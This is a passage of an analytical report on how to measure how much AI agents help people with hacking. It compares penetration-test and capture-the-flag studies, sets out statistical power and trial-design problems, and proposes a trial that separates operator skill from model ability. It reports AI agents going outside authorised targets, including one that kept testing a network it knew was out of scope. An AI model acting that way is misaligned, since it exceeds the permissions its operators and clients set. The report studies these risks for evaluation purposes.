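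| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Valid findings, on average | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got findings on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Out-of-scope actions, median | 0 | 5.5 | 73 |

Assisted testers scored 65.95 points on average and the agent alone scored 76, so the operator's added value was about −10 points. But 65 per cent of the assisted testers found weaknesses on the internal network, where the agent alone found none, so on that measure the added value was strongly positive.

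The agent scored well because it kept working on one website at the edge of the network, where it was finding weaknesses. It reported 22 valid ones, but none took it further in. One tester started on the same website but told the agent to switch to a different application when progress stalled. To an attacker who wanted the company's internal data, that decision would be more useful than the agent's 76 points, because 12 of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network got in through that application.

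Yu and colleagues conclude that people and agents can get further together than either can alone. The comparison with unassisted people is fairly strong, since there were 20 people in each group, but the comparison with the agent is weak because they ran it alone only once. Even if the agent were as likely to get in as the assisted testers, at 65 per cent, it would fail a single run 35 per cent of the time. Three failures in a row would have been much better evidence, since the chance of that at the same success rate is about 4 per cent.

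The same agent can complete a task on one run and fail on the next. AISI found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and a second in three of ten. Anyone who had tested the model only once on the second network would probably have reported that it could not complete it.

More autonomous runs would also have been cheap. The extra spending on the model was about 5 per cent of the participants' pay. If the agent used about as much computation alone as it did with a tester, twenty autonomous runs would have cost roughly as much as one more participant.

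The top scorer worked unassisted. Unassisted testers found 16 weaknesses that no assisted tester found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. Two unassisted testers reached the internal network through its gateway, which no assisted tester managed to do. The assisted group found far more weaknesses overall, but working with the same agent seems to have drawn testers towards the same routes. An expert who follows the agent's lead may therefore miss some weaknesses they would have found alone.

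### What the operators did

Yu and colleagues identified 1,131 times an assisted tester intervened after handing over the task. Two experts independently classified each intervention by its purpose and by what the agent did next. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose of the intervention | Number | Agent then switched to another line of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target, method or next step | 544 | 38.6% |
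| Restrict or stop something | 243 | 44.4% |
| Provide information | 196 | 21.4% |
| Approve a proposal | 193 | 10.4% |
| Ask for information or a check | 146 | 17.1% |
| Point out an error | 40 | 20.0% |

People pointed out an error in fewer than 4 per cent of interventions. They mostly decided where the agent should spend its time. This is consistent with the developers' session in the university contest, where the most useful advice was to stop trying one thing and start on another.

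The classification does not show how much those decisions helped, because it does not record whether the new course was better. One tester told the agent to attack the gateway that two of the unassisted people had got in through. The attack failed, and the agent then got in by the usual route. The tester's instruction still counts as a change of course, though the agent might have got in sooner without it.

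Two other testers faced nearly the same decision. The first tester's agent reported that it had exhausted its attempts to gain control of a machine. The tester told it to keep looking, and it eventually reached the internal network. The second tester's agent reported that it saw no way further in, and the tester believed it and stopped. The first tester did contribute, but that may have required persistence more than expertise. A short program that told the agent to try something else after every such report might have done as well.

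Testers who intervened more often also scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This does not show that intervening more raises the score, because success gives testers more to decide. An agent that has broken into a network has more places to go. The largest share of interventions, 31 per cent, came while testers were extending access they had already gained.

More computation may also partly make up for less human direction. Two testers each used about 500 million tokens. One intervened 83 times and scored 135, while the other intervened 14 times and scored 12. A third intervened 27 times and scored 126, but used about three times as many tokens. With three people, any of these differences could come from skill or luck.

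### Straying outside the authorised targets

Of the 20 assisted testers, 15 took at least one action outside the authorised scope, compared with 2 of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group took 505 such actions and the unassisted group took 8. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the assisted total, but even without them and their matched partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers went outside the scope, compared with 2 of 16 unassisted testers.

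In some of these cases, the agent found a new part of the network and tested it without asking. Others came from an exchange in which neither the agent nor the tester checked the rules. In one, the agent listed an unauthorised network among its suggestions, the tester picked it, and the agent proceeded. The agent later recognised that the network was outside the original scope, but carried on because the tester had approved it.

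The agent alone took 73 such actions, and 16 of the 20 assisted testers took fewer. Operators may therefore have restrained it, though this too is uncertain because the agent ran alone only once. That restraint is much of a human tester's value to a security firm, but it has no value to a criminal, who has no authorised scope to respect. A study of professionals at work can therefore find that people contribute something important without showing that they would make an attack more dangerous.

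The same is partly true of checking the results. Reviewers rejected 25.5 per cent of the weaknesses that assisted testers reported. The paper's totals imply a rate of about 19 per cent for unassisted testers, so the agent increased the number of reports but made them somewhat less reliable. False reports waste a client's time, but they matter less to an attacker, who needs only one real weakness.

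### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies' findings are more alike than their headline conclusions. In both, the best-scoring or only agent, working alone, scored more points than most or all of the people averaged with AI help, and a person helped a stuck agent make progress. The studies seem to conflict because Tang and colleagues emphasise points, while Yu and colleagues emphasise how far people got into the network. Their conclusions would have looked much more alike if the competition had awarded a prize for solving one particular hard challenge, or if only total scores had been published for the penetration test.

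The tasks also gave the agents different kinds of feedback. In a CTF, recovering the flag confirms that the agent has finished, and a failure on one challenge does not affect the next. On an open network, the agent can keep finding minor weaknesses indefinitely without any signal that it should look elsewhere. An operator can contribute more when success depends on choosing what to pursue.

Model strength is harder to compare, because the later study did not necessarily use the stronger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, describes changes that reduce the memory and computation needed for long agent sessions, but these don't necessarily make the model more capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested a related model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks, but on The Last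 Ones it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the best agent in the university contest. If V4.1-Flash has the same weakness, the testers who pushed it into the internal network were making up for a limitation that was already smaller in other models.

The competition also gave its agents more chances than the penetration test did. It had 12 configurations with up to three attempts at each challenge, and its headline result came from the best of the 12. The penetration test had one configuration and one attempt. Picking the best of many results favours the agent, while a single run may overstate or understate its ability. Neither study ran the same configuration repeatedly from start to finish, so neither shows how much of the difference between person and agent was luck.

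### What users of stronger models report

Models have improved a lot since both experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network without help in every completed run, and RAND's retest required almost no help. On such tasks, a skilled operator has little or no room to raise the success rate.

People who used the strongest models of spring 2026 said that expertise still mattered. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* collected reports from early users of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The security company Palo Alto Networks used the models to find 75 flaws, compared with its usual five to ten a month, but about 30 per cent of what the models flagged was false. XBOW, a company that sells AI penetration testing, thought Mythos was excellent at examining source code but weaker at confirming that an exploit worked.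 Its head of AI said the models did best with a person whose skill could match theirs. Cisco warned that the models' claims were "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

These users were defenders, and they mostly describe sorting real flaws from false ones. An attacker can often skip that work by trying each suspected flaw, provided a failed attempt does not raise an alarm. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks also told Axios that attackers already have the necessary expertise. That is true of established attackers, but it does not address the beginners whom the companies' thresholds are about.

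Anthropic, however, reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. That result didn't require security training, but it may have required skill at using AI, which people who build AI models presumably have.

Even experts may be doing less than before. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a penetration tester, reports that many leading vulnerability hunters now complain that their job is mostly running Claude Code. But how hunters spend their time does not show how much they contribute. A hunter who lets the agent work all day may still account for most of the result by choosing the target, which takes a minute.

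A person could still add something to the newest models on difficult targets. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". In Irregular's tests against current, real-world software, the same model working alone succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 30 per cent of the medium ones. The tests had no human operators, so they do not show how many of the failures a person could have prevented.

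### What would show that the added value has vanished

If an agent solves every task in a study alone, the result shows only that a person can't add successes on those tasks. To find out whether operators have become unnecessary in general, researchers would need tasks that the agent sometimes fails and experts practised at using it. Testing only novices wouldn't be enough, because they may add nothing simply through inexperience. The agent should have the same time, tools, computation and number of attempts when working alone as when working with an expert.

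Ruling out a worthwhile benefit from adding an expert takes an equivalence test, which needs many attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, both alone and with an expert. With 20 attempts of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points, so the study could miss a large benefit. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take nearly 200 independent attempts of each kind. A university could afford the autonomous attempts, but could not easily pay for 200 eight-hour expert sessions.

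Researchers should also test the agent with the short program that tells it to carry on whenever it gives up. If the agent does better with experts than alone, but no better than with the program, then it benefits from persistence and the experts' skill adds nothing.

Success rates are not enough to determine whether an expert adds anything to an agent, since the expert might help it complete the same attacks in three hours instead of fifteen, or with fewer actions that would alert a defender. Experts no longer add value only if they make no worthwhile difference to any outcome an attacker cares about. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these outcomes with and without an expert for the strongest models of 2026.

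## What the existing trials can show about real attacks

Meta's 2024 experiment and RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots both tested whether access to a model helps people complete attacks. Most of the gains they found were not statistically significant, which means only that chance could plausibly have produced differences that large. It doesn't show that the chatbots were no help. The effects that the data rule out are those outside the confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the results reasonably well.

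Suppose 15 of 39 novices complete an attack with a model and 8 of 39 complete it without one. The gain is 18 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes gains twice as large as the one observed. These data would rule out a large loss or a gain of 40 points, but they would rule out very little between those extremes.

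Aguirre and colleagues found a gain of 18 points among novices on the easiest attack chain in RAND's trial. If half of the trial's 157 participants were novices and half were technical people, each of the four groups had about 39 members. That split and the success rate of about 20 per cent without a model are both assumptions, because neither figure is in RAND's summary.

### How many participants a trial needs

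The power of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. If p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it, the number needed at the usual 5 per cent significance level is roughly

people per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

To test whether novices gain more than technical participants, researchers have to subtract one gain from the other. The difference is smaller than the novices' gain and includes noise from all four success rates. The table applies the formula to RAND's gains of 18 and 5 points, and the last row extends it to four groups. The starting rates of 20 and 50 per cent are assumed.

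| What the trial should detect | Assumed success rates | People per group | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' gain of 18 points | 20% to 38% | 96 | 192 |
| Technical participants' gain of 5 points | 50% to 55% | 1,562 | 3,124 |
| The 13-point difference between the two gains | All four rates above | 415 | 1,660 |

RAND's trial is the largest randomised one on hacking, and it had fewer people than the first row requires for novices alone. Even if RAND's estimates were exactly right, a trial with 39 people per group would have about a 43 per cent chance of detecting the novices' gain and a 14 per cent chance of detecting that novices gained more than technical participants.

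These figures depend on the assumed starting rates. Detecting an 18-point gain from 2 per cent to 20 would require only about 45 people per arm. The formula also assumes each person attempts one task. RAND's participants attempted several, which gives more information, though less than the same number of attempts by different people would.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 39 novices in each arm, an observed gain must be nearly 20 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 10 points, any significant gain in a trial this size will be roughly double that.

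### Tasks that nearly everyone fails

Researchers have to guess the success rates to choose a sample size before they recruit anyone, and their guesses can be far off. The biology trial's designers expected completion rates at which about 75 people in each arm would give 90 per cent power. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, but only about 6 per cent of participants finished.

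*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that, because so few participants finished, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73 per cent to detect a tripling. If models had raised the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12, the trial would probably not have detected it.

This is a floor effect, and the harder chains in RAND's trial had it too. If none of 78 people with a model completes a chain, the true success rate could still be almost 4 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce nearly 400 successful attacks. A model that tripled the success rate from 1 per cent to 3 would be important to a regulator, but a trial would need about 765 people per arm to detect the increase.

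Scoring partial progress helps, because people who fail at different points then get different scores. The biology researchers estimated how far participants got through each task and found an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped. They also analysed the tasks together and estimated that the completion rate for the core sequence was 1.32 times as high with access (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people with models had completed it. The estimate favoured access because people with models did better on other tasks. It therefore depends on the assumption that models help similarly across tasks, which is doubtful because they gave so much wrong advice on one of them.

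Growing cells was the only later task that most participants could do, and whether the difference between the arms was statistically significant depends on which participants the researchers count. Among all participants, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people after randomisation, but the arms lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, so any distortion is probably small. The two results are so similar that it would be a mistake to call one positive and the other negative.

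The biology trial is also weak evidence about hacking, because hackers work at a computer and clumsiness at a laboratory bench cannot hold them back. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices working only at a computer were far more accurate with models than without them.

### Refusals, controls and practice

Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial ran into refusals, which may have hidden some of what the models could do. In the biology trial, the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, so those filters cannot explain its weak result. Refusals can also change during a study. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a researcher preparing a cybersecurity experiment reported many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. The provider had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants work before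 such an update and others after it, they receive different treatments even though the model's name is the same.

The control arm has the opposite problem, since its members may get unintended help from AI. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so "ordinary web search" includes a language model unless researchers block it. The biology trial blocked these answers, but 4 of its 76 controls still admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI tools, in up to a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions, though other controls may have used AI without admitting it.

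Contamination shrinks the measured effect and reduces a trial's statistical power. Suppose a quarter of the controls get as much help from AI as the people assigned to use it. In the example with novices, the controls' success rate rises from 20 to 24.5 per cent and the measured gain falls from 18 points to 13.5. The number of people needed per arm nearly doubles, from 96 to about 180.

One of Paskov's interviewees expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where controls usually can't get the drug. Paying for success makes volunteers more like real attackers but also gives controls a reason to cheat. Some researchers therefore let participants admit at the end to breaking the rules without losing their pay. The researchers can then analyse the data with and without the participants who admitted it.

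Most participants are also less practised with the models than a committed attacker would be. Everyone in the biology trial had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, while the contestants Tang and colleagues studied watched a two-minute video. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. Another complained that studies measure how well people use AI now, when release decisions often depend on how well they will use it in a few years.

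### How a time limit changes the result

A model that only speeds people up can appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on the time limit the researchers set. Suppose an attack takes an average of 40 hours without a model and 20 with one, and that in each case anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in each hour.

| Time limit | Finish without the model | Finish with the model | Gain |
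|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 5% | 2 points |
| 8 hours | 18% | 33% | 15 points |
| 28 hours | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 160 hours | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

The model gives the same help in every row. A one-hour session like Meta's would miss most of its effect, and RAND's eight hours would show more. But if attackers are willing to spend a month, the model barely changes their success rate, because nearly all of them would have succeeded without it. They would still save about half their time, which they could use on other targets.

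Short sessions therefore estimate uplift for attackers who give up after the same amount of time, and don't always understate it. If some people could never finish without the model, the gain would persist in longer sessions. Researchers can tell whether the model only speeds people up or lets some finish who otherwise couldn't by recording when each person finishes and running at least some sessions long enough for the unaided group's completion rate to level off.

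### Models outdated by the time of publication

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have outpaced even the faster trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks models can complete would become almost four times as long in nine months, which is how long RAND's trial took from start to publication.

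The biology trial had the same problem on a smaller scale. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Setting up and running it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR regards staff as a greater obstacle than money, since a leading biology benchmark, which tests models without human participants, cost more, an estimated $2.9 million.

METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. If models' scores when working alone predicted uplift in the last trial, evaluators would have some reason to rely on those scores until the next one. This works only if a company can still act on a bad result, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. It cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

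The results of a control arm should stay valid longer than those of an AI arm, because people without AI do not double their abilities every few months. METR counts the measurement of unaided novices among the biology trial's main achievements, since experts had disagreed about what novices could do. RAND's retest also relied on older control results when it compared 2026 agents with people who had attempted the challenges months before. Using old controls in place of new ones is still risky because other things change too, as the early studies at Leeds showed.

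Evaluators can also miss a large cumulative change if they compare each model only with the previous one. An interviewee in Paskov's study called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten successive models adds 3 percentage points to novices' success rate, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is 30 points. A trial whose control group used the previous model would measure only the latest 3 points, so regulators may also need a trial whose control group has no AI.

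### Why a trial may overstate the danger

In a hacking exercise, somebody has planted a weakness and checked that the flag can be reached, so participants know that persistence can succeed. An attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether it has a usable weakness, and a model's false leads may waste more time there. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, asked "who cares about the uplift" if the test systems were not realistic enough.

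Trials also leave out parts of the crime. The biology trial provided a laboratory, equipment and materials, and hacking trials usually provide a target. A criminal has to choose a target, avoid identification and find a way to profit. Suppose a model raises the success rate of break-ins from 20 per cent to 40, but only one successful intruder in ten makes any money. The share of attempts that make money then also doubles, but only from 2 per cent to 4, a gain of 2 percentage points instead of 20. A model that also helped with the other stages could add much more, but a trial of the break-in alone would not show this.

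Most test targets are passive. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond, and point out that AI may be helping defenders as well. On a long attack chain, detection can matter more than hacking skill. If each of 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack, an agent that never makes a technical mistake will finish only 19 per cent of the time. If it takes 64 steps where a careful human would take 32, that falls to about 4 per cent. But an agent might also finish before anyone has time to respond. Researchers can't learn which effect is larger from tests on a network with no defenders.

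Volunteers are also imperfect substitutes for criminals. They signed up for the work, researchers usually pay them, and they do not risk prison. Participants in the biology trial earned an hourly wage and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Many people outside a trial would give up sooner, so the gain among volunteers may be larger than among everyone with access to the model.

But a trial that assigns every participant an attack also cannot measure how many people would have attempted one. Suppose 1,000 novices a year attempt an attack without a model and 2 per cent succeed, which makes 20 successful attacks. If access to a model raises the success rate to 5 per cent and also persuades 2,000 more people to try, there will be 150. The trial would measure the 2.5-fold increase in the success rate but not the 7.5-fold increase in successful attacks.

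Participants also know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they work, and there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. In the biology trial, people without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they had. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so disappointment at not having a model probably did not distort that trial much. It might distort the results of a hacking contest where the prize goes to the fastest.

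### Mammography in the laboratory and in the clinic

Breast screening is a rare case where results from test sets can be compared with what happened in practice. The FDA approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, in 1998. Early support came from laboratory studies of how well the programs marked cancers on selected mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for the technology in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

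Reader studies could make the programs look useful. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been judged normal, 31 of them from women who later developed cancer between screenings. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2 per cent of their readings of those 31 mammograms without the computer and 42.1 per cent with it. With the computer, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 23.9 per cent compared with 16.9 per cent.

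In that study, using the computer led to about two extra false alarms for every extra cancer found (118 against 58). But a quarter of the cases had cancer, compared with around five in a thousand in ordinary screening. If the radiologists behaved the same way in ordinary screening, they would find one extra cancer for about every 140 extra false alarms. The true figure would differ because the study's cancers were unusually hard to spot, but a change of that size would still matter to clinics. In practice, radiologists have to dismiss nearly all of the computer's marks, and they may also dismiss the few that point to cancer.

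Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read in practice between 2003 and 2009. With the computer, radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 91.6 per cent of women without cancer. Without it, the figures were 87.3 and 91.4 per cent. The results were no better after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year with the technology, so inexperience does not explain them.

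Lehman and colleagues did not randomly assign use of the computer, so hospitals that used it might have differed from those that didn't. To reduce this problem, they compared 107 radiologists' results with and without it. These radiologists detected 83.3 per cent of cancers with the computer and 89.6 per cent without it. The researchers warn against reading too much into this subgroup, and these radiologists typically used the computer for over 90 per cent of their mammograms, so the unaided readings may have come from unusual settings. It is safer to conclude that the researchers found no benefit than that the computer did harm.

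A hacking exercise is far more likely to contain a weakness than a randomly chosen part of a real network is, much as a medical test set can contain a higher share of cancers than doctors see in practice. When a model flags something in an exercise, following it up is usually worthwhile. On a real network, the operator may have to check hundreds of false leads, and any of those checks may raise an alarm.

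Newer AI did better in a trial conducted during ordinary screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

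The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The reduction was not statistically significant, but the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the interval rules out any increase above 18 per cent. The result was still informative because the trial was large and the researchers had specified the harm they needed to exclude.

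An AI company could use the same method to show that its model gives novices little help. If it treated gains of up to 5 percentage points as negligible, and 20 per cent of novices succeeded with or without the model, the trial would need about 1,000 people per arm. The published hacking trials are all much smaller.

The Swedish trial tested AI and a new workflow together. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and it also helped them find suspicious areas. The improvement may have come partly from the help with detection and partly from giving more attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Separating these effects would take two more groups, one with only the sorting and one with only the help with detection. The contrast with the American study can't show that better software made the difference either, since Sweden also changed how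 radiologists worked. The trial does show that the combination improved detection in the setting where people would use it, which is what a health service needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

### What each hacking study can answer

News reports sometimes draw conclusions that a study's design can't support. The headline of Mitchell (2026), *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, is a causal claim about the NeuroGrid contest, but the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. The AI teams also solved more challenges than human-only teams at every level of the ranking that Hack The Box compared, so the contest does not show that AI held rookies back. The table lists, for each main study, a question its design can address and one it leaves open.

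| Study | Question it can answer | Question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues (Meta, 2024) | Did people get further in a second hour, with a chatbot, than in a first hour without one? | How much of the change came from the chatbot and how much from practice? |
| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND's trial) | Did access to 2025 chatbots make a very large difference to people below expert level? | Did novices gain more than technical participants? |
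| Sperisen and colleagues (RAND's retest) | Could 2026 agents solve the same challenges with almost no guidance? | How often would recruited novices succeed with those agents? |
| Basque and colleagues | Did people with some training understand two particular programs faster with a chatbot? | Would the result hold for other programs, and did experts gain less? |
| Hack The Box (NeuroGrid) | How did teams that chose to use agents perform against teams that did not? | How would the same teams have done without agents? |
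| Tang and colleagues | How did agents working alone score against student teams on new challenges? | How much did the chatbot add to the students' scores, or a skilled operator to an agent's? |
| Yu and colleagues | How much did access to an agent add for mostly experienced testers on one network? | How often would the agent reach the internal network alone? |
| AISI (Zero Energy) | Could a model take over a hardened network that nobody was actively defending? | How much would the model add to what a given attacker could already do? |

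## A trial that could divide the credit

None of these studies has compared novices and experts, each with and without a model, and the model alone on the same tasks. A single trial could do this with about 240 people and 24 tasks. The model should be an agent, since testers now mostly use agents. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 91 per cent of the 159 people who used language models for penetration testing relied mainly on some kind of agent, and 9 per cent on a chatbot.

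### Testing both kinds of skill first

Every participant takes two tests before the trial. The first is a set of short hacking exercises without AI, covering the trial's four types of task: websites, networks, operating systems and compiled programs. In the second, participants direct an agent through jobs unrelated to security, such as finding out why a set of accounts doesn't add up. At least one should be a job that the agent tends to report as finished when it isn't. Participants score points for correct results within a fixed computing budget.

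Keeping security out of the second test lets researchers measure the two skills separately, which the university contest's measure could not do. Kelly and colleagues expect these skills to affect how much a participant benefits from AI more than any other characteristic does, and they recommend testing participants' performance as well as asking about their experience.

The researchers use cut-offs fixed in advance to sort the participants into four groups of 60, one for each combination of high and low scores on the two tests. Skilled hackers with little practice at using AI will be the hardest to find, and the university contest had only three. Without them, the researchers can't tell whether experts do well with a model because they understand hacking or because they are used to AI.

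### Search, model and script

Each participant works under two conditions. In one, they have web search and the usual hacking tools, with AI-written answers blocked. In the other, they also have the agent. Kelly and colleagues recommend using the same screen layout in both conditions, with the AI features switched off in the control condition, so that the benefit of a better workspace is not credited to the model.

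In a third condition, someone who knows nothing about security starts the agent and follows a fixed script. They paste in the task sheet that participants receive. If the agent asks a question or offers a choice, they tell it to use its own judgement and stay within the authorised targets. If it stops early, they tell it to try something else, and if it produces nothing for 15 minutes, they restart it. They do nothing else, and the computer logs every message.

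Even tests meant to run without people need rules like these. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that the agent sometimes paused for instructions, even though the experiments were designed to have no human involvement. The researchers did not measure how often this happened or how much difference it made. Researchers can also easily give people and models different tasks by mistake, as Zhang and colleagues did when they left a required section of the prompt out of the participants' version of their long virology task.

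The script includes an instruction for the agent to continue, so skilled operators are unlikely to outperform it through persistence alone. An expert who followed the script would add nothing, so the researchers don't need to assign experts to this condition, and the same runs can serve as the comparison for all four groups.

The agent gets 20 scripted runs at each task, 480 in all, with the same time limit and computing budget as the participants' agents. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents on 39 CTF challenges, averaged three runs of each. That can be enough for an overall average, but it gives little information about any one task. If a model solves a task half the time, three runs will all succeed or all fail in a quarter of cases, and the model will appear to solve the task always or never.

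### Sessions and first plans

Each participant attempts four new tasks, one of each type, in four-hour sessions on separate days. A randomly chosen half have the agent in the first two sessions, and the rest have it in the last two. Within each skill group, every task appears equally often with and without the agent. Each task is attempted 20 times with the agent and 20 times without it, to match the 20 scripted runs. If the results show signs of carry-over, the researchers can analyze only the first two sessions.

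In one randomly chosen session under each condition, participants spend the first 20 minutes examining the target and then write down how they plan to get in, before they can use the agent or web search. Graders who do not know the condition judge whether the plan could work. The researchers compare the plan with the agent's first proposal and the participant's next steps to see whether the participant gave up a good idea for a bad one or ignored a good suggestion. Comparing these sessions with the others shows whether writing a plan changes the results. Planted errors would need separate tasks because they would lower the success rates the trial is meant to measure.

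The model must stay the same throughout the trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 during Zhang and colleagues' study, and the researchers made it available to participants halfway through. Only 11 per cent of participants used it, and it made no significant difference, but a bigger improvement could have. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that AI companies guarantee researchers a fixed model version for the length of a study.

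### What each comparison estimates

A participant succeeds by recovering the flag within four hours, and each score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Person with model minus person with search, same skill group | Access effect |
| Person with model minus scripted runs | Operator's added value |
| Novices' access effect minus experts' access effect | Skill interaction |
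| Novices with model against experts with search | Substitution comparison |
| Scripted runs minus person with search | What people would gain by leaving the whole task to the agent |

The second and last rows add up to the access effect. The trial can therefore separate the benefit of simply handing over the task from whatever people add or spoil by taking part.

A regression makes fuller use of the data, because it uses each person's exact test scores instead of sorting people into high and low:

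score = b₀ + b₁M + b₂K + b₃(M × K) + b₄A + b₅(M × A) + b₆R + b₇L + operator + task + (M × operator) + (M × task) + (R × task) + remainder

M is 1 when a participant has the model, and R is 1 for a scripted run. K and A are the participant's scores for security and for using AI, each minus the average, and L is 1 in the last two sessions. For scripted runs, K, A, L and the operator terms are zero. The operator and task terms are random effects, which treat the operators and tasks as samples, as in the radiology studies.

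For someone of average skill, b₁ is the access effect and b₁ − b₆ is the operator's added value. If b₃ is negative, people with more security skill gain less from the model, so the model narrows the gap between them and less skilled people. The sum b₂ + b₃ is how much security skill still matters once people have the model, and the gap closes only if that sum is zero.

Kelly and colleagues recommend testing interactions directly, as a test of b₃ would, and warn that this takes about four times as many people as testing an average effect. With 120 people on each side of the security cut-off, the margin of error on the skill interaction would be roughly 12 points for these 24 tasks.

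They also want new claims about AI's effects to meet a significance level of 0.005 instead of 0.05, which takes about 70 per cent more people for the same power. The stricter level reduces the risk of announcing effects that don't exist. But missing a real effect may be the worse mistake in safety testing, so a regulator should not treat a result that misses the stricter level as reassuring. Researchers who want to claim that operators add nothing would need an equivalence test.

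### Two possible results

Suppose the trial gives these results, in per cent.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Person with search | 10 | 50 |
| Person with model | 80 | 80 |
| Scripted runs | 80 | 80 |
| Access effect | 70 | 30 |
| Operator's added value | 0 | 0 |

If novices and experts do equally well with the model, and neither group does better than someone following a script, then the operator's skill no longer matters once they have the model. This result would support the second position, that evaluators should test the model without a skilled operator, because the scripted runs would have predicted everyone's score with the model. The access effect would still be much larger for novices, because they could do so little without the model, but the trial can show this only if it includes the search condition.

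Now suppose the trial gives these results instead.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Person with search | 10 | 30 |
| Person with model | 20 | 60 |
| Scripted runs | 15 | 15 |
| Access effect | 10 | 30 |
| Operator's added value | 5 | 45 |

Here the model doubles people's scores, so it adds more points for those with more skill. This supports the third position, that the model has no single contribution. The average access effect of 20 points doesn't match the gain in either group, and the model tested alone would score 15, although experts can reach 60 with it.

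The records can then help explain the experts' 45 points. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 attempts, an expert told the agent to abandon what it was doing, and 24 of those attempts succeeded. The researchers replay those 30 attempts from just before the instruction, leaving it out. If only three now succeed, those instructions account for 21 of the 45 points. Such replays give the fourth position, which relies on records, much stronger support than logs alone.

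A real trial could produce the first pattern on easy tasks and the second on hard ones. The first is more likely on challenges like RAND's, which Claude Code solved with hardly any guidance.

Dividing the credit from either result requires a further rule. One such rule, the Shapley value, would assign the expert 25 of the experts' 80 points in the first table because the expert could have succeeded half the time alone, even though removing the expert would not change the result. Asking which figure a particular decision needs is more useful than dividing the credit.

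### Which figure for which decision

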